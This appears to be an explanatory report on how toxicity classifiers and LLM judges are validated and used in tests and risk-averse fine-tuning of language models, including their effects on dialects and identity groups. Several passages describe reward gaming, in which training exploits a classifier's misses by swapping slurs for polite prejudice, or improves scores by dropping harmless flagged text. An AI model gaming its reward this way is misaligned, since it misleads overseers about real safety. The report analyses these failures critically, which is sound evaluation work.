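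Hu's team also tested GPT-4o-mini on HateCheck and a Singaporean version of it, two collections of test sentences with known labels. It classified between 93% and 99% of the sentences correctly, depending on the language. This shows that it can recognise hateful statements, but the models being judged received those statements as input. A reply that politely agrees with a hateful statement may be harder to recognise as hateful, especially if the judge doesn't see the statement.

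A more informative check would report separately how many hateful texts the judge catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags, using a sample with enough of both.

### A check with plenty of toxic text

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making language models less toxic, using prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. The judge, an open model called OLMo2-32B, rated each continuation from 0 to 2. The researchers also rated 200 continuations themselves, using the judge's instructions and without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings matched the judge's on 172 continuations and differed by one point on the other 28.

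The team measured agreement with a linearly weighted kappa, which counts a difference of two points as twice as bad as a difference of one:

kappa = 1 − (average observed difference / average difference expected by chance).

The average observed difference was 28/200 = 0.14 and kappa was 0.856, so the average difference expected by chance must have been 0.14/(1 − 0.856) = 0.97. The chance difference can hardly exceed 1 on this scale, and it gets that high only if about half the ratings are 0 and half are 2. So the sample must have contained plenty of both toxic and harmless text, in roughly equal amounts.

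This makes the result much stronger than 86% agreement alone would be. A judge that gave every continuation the same rating would have a kappa of zero. The human raters' kappa averaged 0.82 on a separate set of 30 texts, which covered other qualities besides toxicity, so the judge seems to have agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The same error rates would produce a lower kappa on ordinary output, where toxic text is rare.

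### Whose judgement does the judge match?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored these models' output for toxicity and emotional awareness, and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

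The experts may not represent the people whose ratings the models learned from. Even within each demographic group, raters agreed little about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, slightly below the 0.49 in Welbl's study. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so a single judge score cannot match both groups. High agreement with experts doesn't show whether the judge's scores are closer to men's ratings or women's.

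Ali and colleagues report that, by the judge's scores, models trained on women's ratings became less toxic than models trained on men's ratings. If the judge's scores match women's ratings more closely than men's, they would tend to favour the models trained on women's ratings. Men might rate the two sets of models as equally toxic. The researchers could test this by asking men and women to rate a sample of the output.

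### Judges and classifiers on the same texts

Comparisons between LLM judges and classifiers are fairer when both score the same texts, because differences in correlation between studies may just reflect different texts or raters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested LLM judges, Perspective and Detoxify on the same sentences, which people had rated for toxicity. On average, Perspective's ratings were too low by 0.82 and Detoxify's by 1.03. The LLM judges underrated toxicity much less, and the paper concludes that they are largely preferable to the two classifiers.

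That conclusion is reasonable for anyone who needs scores on the same scale as human ratings, but an average error is easy to correct. If a classifier rated every sentence one point too low, it would still rank the sentences correctly, and adding one point would make its scores match the human ratings. Part of the classifiers' error may also come from comparing a probability of toxicity with a rating of severity, as in Kumar's study. Comparing rank correlations would show whether the judges also order the sentences better.

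The paper also found that LLM judges depend heavily on their set-up. It tested 240 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model on toxicity and sentiment, and 67% of the resulting judges differed significantly from the human ratings. Those judges were not necessarily bad, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with enough texts. A more worrying finding is that changing the set-up can change which language model looks best. No judge model was clearly the best. A validation study therefore applies only to the exact prompt and scale that it tested, much as an agreement figure for Perspective applies only to one version.

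*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* compared LLM judges and a classifier on text known to be machine-generated. On its nine-language dataset, the best version of the classifier metric beat all the general LLM judges only in Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language, and a DeepSeek reasoning model had the highest correlation with human ratings in Russian.

On a second Russian dataset, however, the classifier metric agreed with human raters better than the previous classifier metric and both LLM judges tested. The researchers called this surprising because nearly all the LLM judges had beaten it on the first Russian dataset. The second dataset contained rewrites of 875 toxic sentences instead of 100, so the result wasn't just chance in a small sample. Which tool agrees better with people can evidently depend on the texts, even within one language and task.

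Part of the LLM judges' advantage on the first dataset may come from the question they answered. They had to say which of two texts was more toxic, choosing from the same three options as the human raters. The classifier scored each text separately, and a formula turned the scores into a measure of improvement. Macocco's team likewise gave its raters and its judge the same instructions. An LLM judge can follow a particular definition of toxicity or take a user's question into account, while a comment-trained classifier always applies what it learned from its labels. This is a real advantage for LLM judges, but it disappears if researchers give them a vague prompt.

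### Do the two kinds of tool rank models differently?

A scorer that agrees better with human raters on individual texts does not always lead to different conclusions about models. Macocco and colleagues also scored the models' output with a small RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier. They averaged its results over 1,000 continuations for each of 48 combinations of model and method, and compared these averages with the judge's. The Spearman correlation was 0.96, so for choosing among these methods, the small classifier would have given nearly the same ranking for much less money.

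This high model-level agreement has two limits. The 48 combinations included methods that reduced toxicity a lot and methods that barely reduced it, and such large differences are easy to rank. The comparison also used the LLM judge as the standard, so any errors it shared with the classifier would have raised the correlation. The human check on 200 texts makes serious errors by the judge unlikely, but it averages only about four texts per combination, far too few to check the ranking.

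Results from a hosted LLM judge can also be hard to compare over time, as old Perspective results were. The company can update or withdraw the model, and a new version may rate the same text differently. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, and ask anyone who uses an LLM judge for toxicity to publish its settings and instructions. OLMo2-32B meets the first recommendation because researchers can keep a copy of it. With a hosted judge, they would need to keep a set of human-rated texts and rescore it before each new comparison, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended for Perspective in 2023.

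## What do these errors do to tests and training that target the worst outputs?

Developers often worry more about a model's worst outputs than its typical ones, because one abusive reply can do harm that polite replies don't undo. Both RealToxicityPrompts measures therefore depend on the highest of 25 scores for each prompt, and some newer training methods learn mainly from the outputs with the worst scores. Classifier errors matter more here because picking the highest scores also picks the texts whose toxicity the classifier overrates most.

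### False alarms among 25 continuations

Suppose a language model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. The chance that it flags at least one of 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, so the model's measured probability of toxicity is 22%. For a second nontoxic model with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the measured probability is about 5%. Neither model ever produces toxic text, but someone comparing these scores would conclude that the first is more than four times as likely to do so.

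The result also depends on how many continuations the researchers draw.

| Continuations per prompt | False-alarm rate 0.2% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 25 | 5% | 22% | 40% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% | 87% |

These figures are calculated as if every prompt had the same false-alarm rate. But a prompt about beer or a gay couple may set off many false alarms while most prompts set off none. If 4% of prompts had a false-alarm rate of 25% and the rest had none, the overall rate would still be 1%, but the probability of toxicity would be only about 4%. So 22% is the maximum for a 1% false-alarm rate when continuations are drawn independently from each prompt.

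Misses affect this measure less when a prompt leads to several toxic continuations, because the classifier has to catch only one. If it catches 80% of toxic texts and a prompt produces three, it will flag at least one 99% of the time. Having several toxic continuations doesn't help if the model keeps writing the same kind of politely worded prejudice and the classifier misses it every time.

Suppose that 0.5% of a model's continuations are toxic, and that the classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 2.39% of all continuations. With 25 continuations per prompt, the measured probability of toxicity (the chance that at least one is flagged) is 1 − 0.9761²⁵, or 45%, but only 12% of prompts actually lead to a toxic continuation (1 − 0.995²⁵).

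Expected maximum toxicity has the same problem. Suppose a classifier scores 99% of harmless continuations at 0.10 and mistakenly scores the other 1% at 0.90. The average score is 0.108, but the expected maximum over 25 continuations is 0.778 × 0.10 + 0.222 × 0.90 = 0.28.

The measure can rise without any false alarms. If a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, the expected highest of 25 scores is about 0.20. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, it is about 0.29, although the average score is 0.15 in both cases. A model that writes about more varied subjects may therefore look more toxic than one that writes the same sort of text every time.

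Welbl and colleagues reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.18 on non-toxic prompts for the model with all three detoxification methods. Its probability of toxicity, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, was only 0.01, so those prompts can have contributed little more than 0.01 to the 0.18. Nearly all the rest came from continuations that Perspective scored as harmless. Lowering the expected maximum further would mostly mean reducing the scores of harmless text.

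### Conditional value at risk

Ordinary training against a toxicity score tries to lower the average, so a model can improve by making harmless text score even lower while its worst outputs stay the same. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes. For a toxicity score S and a chosen fraction α,

CVaR = average of S over the outputs with S ≥ q,

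where q is the score that a fraction α of the outputs reach or exceed. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, it approaches the score of the single worst output.

If one of ten outputs scores 0.90, another scores 0.50 and eight harmless ones score 0.10, the average is 0.22 and the CVaR for the worst 20% is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70. If the harmless outputs' scores fall to 0.02, the average drops to 0.156, but CVaR stays at 0.70 because it averages only the two highest scores.

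CVaR also gives more weight to false alarms. If false alarms make up 1% of a harmless model's outputs, they make up 5% of the worst fifth and all of the worst hundredth. The expected maximum of 25 scores is a similar measure. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it equals the average of the worst 7.7% of scores.

### How risk-averse training works

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to toxicity scores. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text, receives a reward for it and adjusts so that well-rewarded text becomes more likely. The reward came from toxic-bert, one of Unitary's comment-trained classifiers. In the version that completes Wikipedia comments, the procedure runs as follows:

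1. Train GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, so that it already writes some acceptable continuations.
2. Give the model the first few words of 128 comments and let it write up to 32 tokens after each.
3. Score the continuations with toxic-bert. The less toxic the score, the higher the reward.
4. Keep only the continuations with the lowest rewards. In the first 30 rounds, keep all 128. Then reduce the number steadily until, from round 274, only the worst 20% remain.
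5. Update the model on the continuations that remain. A continuation becomes less likely if it did worse than a second network had predicted, and more likely if it did better. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
6. Repeat for 288 rounds in total.

Between rounds 30 and 274, the share of continuations kept in round i is 1 − 0.8 × (i − 30)/244. This is 60%, or 77 continuations, halfway through in round 152, and 20%, or 26, in round 274. The slow start matters because a model trained only on its failures has few examples of what to write instead.

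The ranking compares continuations of different prompts, so the worst 20% may be mostly responses to toxic prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the tail separately for each prompt. Its method samples several responses to a prompt, and a small network predicts the reward cutoff for the worst fraction α. The language model also takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it.

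### What ends up in the tail

The classifier in the earlier example catches 80% of toxic texts and flags 2% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of a model's outputs are toxic, 100,000 outputs contain 500 toxic texts, of which the classifier flags 400. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless texts. So about five in six of the 2,390 flagged texts are harmless, and training pushes the model away from these just as it does from the toxic ones.

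In a batch of 128, the classifier would flag about three texts, of which only 0.5 on average would be toxic. The other 23 of the worst 26 would be texts it scored as harmless. Weighting each text by its distance from the cut-off, as the standard CVaR formula does, would reduce their influence, but Chaudhary's simplified version selects the worst texts without it.

The proportion changes a great deal with the model's base rate.

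| Share of outputs that are toxic | Toxic and flagged, per 100,000 | Harmless but flagged, per 100,000 | Harmless share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 18% |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,990 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 96% |

Chaudhary's team made 30% of its training prompts toxic, so its models probably started nearer the top of the table. But successful training moves a model down the table, so the signal becomes less reliable as the model improves, for the same reason that most high scores in Welbl's detoxified models were false alarms.

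False alarms do more harm in training when they share a subject or dialect. If many of the wrongly flagged texts mention gay people or are written in African-American English, the unwanted updates add up, and the model learns to avoid that subject or dialect. Random errors would only slow training, because their updates would largely cancel out. The evidence on identity terms and dialect suggests that many of the errors are systematic.

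Training can also exploit misses. A model that replaces slurs with polite prejudice gets a higher reward, just as it would for becoming harmless.

### Measured results of tail-focused training

The method works when judged by toxic-bert's scores. Chaudhary and colleagues compared average rewards for continuations of the riskiest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The average was 1.66 for GPT-2, 2.56 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.83 after risk-averse training. These averages cover all the continuations of those prompts, so they don't measure the worst continuations directly.

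Liu and colleagues measured the worst continuations. Most of their results come from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, though they also tested larger ones. The table gives average toxic-bert scores on RealToxicityPrompts. The second and third rows are for models trained with Chaudhary's method, using different values of α.

| Version of Pythia-70M | Worst 20% of continuations | Worst 80% of continuations |
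|---|---|---|
| Untrained original | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Liu's adjustable model | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% hardly changed the broad average but cut the score of the worst fifth by almost two-thirds. This is good evidence that focusing training on the worst outputs changes those outputs, at least as toxic-bert measures them. It doesn't establish how much real toxicity fell, because toxic-bert also supplied the reward.

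Liu's team therefore had Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter LLM, judge the safety of the outputs. The untrained model beat the adjustable one in at most 2.4% of comparisons on RealToxicityPrompts, so it's unlikely that training only exploited quirks of toxic-bert. But a safety judge will also give high ratings to a model that has stopped writing about gay people, since text on other subjects is safe.

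Neither team had people rate the outputs. Liu and colleagues say that training against an imperfect scorer may produce superficial improvements, and they leave human ratings to future work.

Chaudhary and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the model's ordinary writing. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In one run on RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity on non-toxic text was 155 after risk-averse training, a small increase of about 5% over the 147 after ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 174 before any further training. The text was also about as varied as before.

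But an overall average can hide much worse performance on a small group of texts. If 2% of the test texts mentioned a minority group and their perplexity doubled, the average would rise by only about 2%. To detect this, researchers would have to compute perplexity separately for each group or dialect, as some have done in studies of other detoxification methods.

### Side effects of other detoxification methods

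The strictest data filter made Welbl's model much worse at predicting toxic documents, as intended, but also somewhat worse at predicting harmless ones. Loss rose by 34% on the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic and by 7% on the least toxic. The 7% increase matters more for ordinary use. Averaged over all documents, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this may be due to the smaller training set, though the team saw no sign that the model had memorised it.

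Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model's loss was nearly the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering raised it more.

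Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with methods that train or steer a model using Civil Comments labels. They detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One of the methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

The gap widened as detoxification became stronger. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. With GeDi, a method that adjusts each word's probability using a second language model, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested. Few developers would use that setting, but the gap increased steadily at weaker settings too, which suggests that the bias comes from detoxification itself.

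Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so Xu's team also had crowd workers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The team used 50 prompts in each dialect, and three workers judged each pair. All four methods reduced toxicity but made the continuations worse, especially after prompts in African-American English, where every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often in that dialect as in White-aligned English.

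The methods had learned from comments but were tested on tweets, which probably caused part of the general loss of quality. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between groups to spurious correlations in the labels, which arise partly because crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse.

Loss can also understate these effects. Suppose a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its old probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. If the filter rejected each text about women with a probability of 99% and accepted everything else, the model would almost stop writing about women, but its loss per token on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by no more than 4.6/100 = 0.046. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn against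 treating a small gap in loss as evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

There are strong reasons to expect the same side effects from tail-focused training, though this is an inference. Toxic-bert learned from similar labels, and the method concentrates on the texts where false alarms are most common. However, the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much the model can forget, while data filtering has no such limit. Measuring perplexity by dialect before and after risk-averse training would be easy, since Chaudhary and colleagues have published their code and GPT-2 is small enough to train in an hour or two.

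### When one classifier trains and grades the model

Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because it was also the classifier in the automatic test. This made the filter as effective as possible by the test's standard, but it also meant that removing harmless text would count as progress whenever Perspective had wrongly flagged it.

The earlier example of 100,000 outputs shows how misleading this can be. Suppose one developer's training removes the 400 toxic texts that the classifier flags but none of its false alarms. Another developer's training removes all 1,990 false alarms but none of the toxic texts. In both cases, harmless texts that the classifier doesn't flag replace the removed ones.

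| | Before training | Toxic texts removed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged texts | 2,390 | 1,990 | 400 |
| Probability of toxicity, 25 continuations | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Prompts that really lead to a toxic continuation | 12% | 2.5% | 12% |

The first developer's score barely changes even though four-fifths of the toxic text is gone, while the second developer gets an excellent result without making the model any safer. Training against the classifier also pushes the model towards the second outcome, because false alarms are five times as common as correct flags and each flag lowers the reward by about the same amount, whether or not it is correct.

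Real detoxification removes some of both, and people confirmed that Welbl's models had become less toxic, so circular grading can still get the direction of change right. The danger is greater in reinforcement learning, which reinforces whichever of the model's wordings score well, than in data filtering, which only determines which documents the model is trained on.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective as a source of labels, a filter and a grader ended up "rewarding errors rather than catching them". The same can happen with two related classifiers. In Chaudhary's test on RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective determined which prompts counted as toxic, while toxic-bert supplied both the training reward and the final score. A separate grader helps only if its errors differ from those of the classifier used in training.

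### Setting the limit by human ratings

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits the CVaR of human ratings without changing the language model. People first rate several responses to each prompt in a sample. The method then finds the highest classifier-score cut-off that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings for accepted responses below a chosen limit. For a new prompt, the model generates responses until one scores below the cut-off.

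With enough rated prompts, the limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, however poorly the classifier agrees with people. But a poor classifier needs a stricter cut-off, so the model has to write more responses to get one that passes. If only one in four passes, the model has to write four on average for each one it uses.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify's scores stood in for human ratings, and a version of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample served as the classifier. The cost fell as the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78. Because no people rated the text, the experiment tests the mathematics, not how well Detoxify tracks human judgement.

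Human ratings would have the same problem with maximums, because the method rates each set of accepted responses by its worst member. If a set contained 32 harmless responses and each had a 3% chance of being mistakenly rated toxic, 62% of such sets would be rated toxic. These mistakes would make the cut-off too strict. Having more people rate each response would reduce the problem.

The guarantee also covers only toxicity, and only for prompts like those in the rated sample. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless text about gay people, the cut-off will reject more of that text, and the model will have to try again more often or decline to answer.
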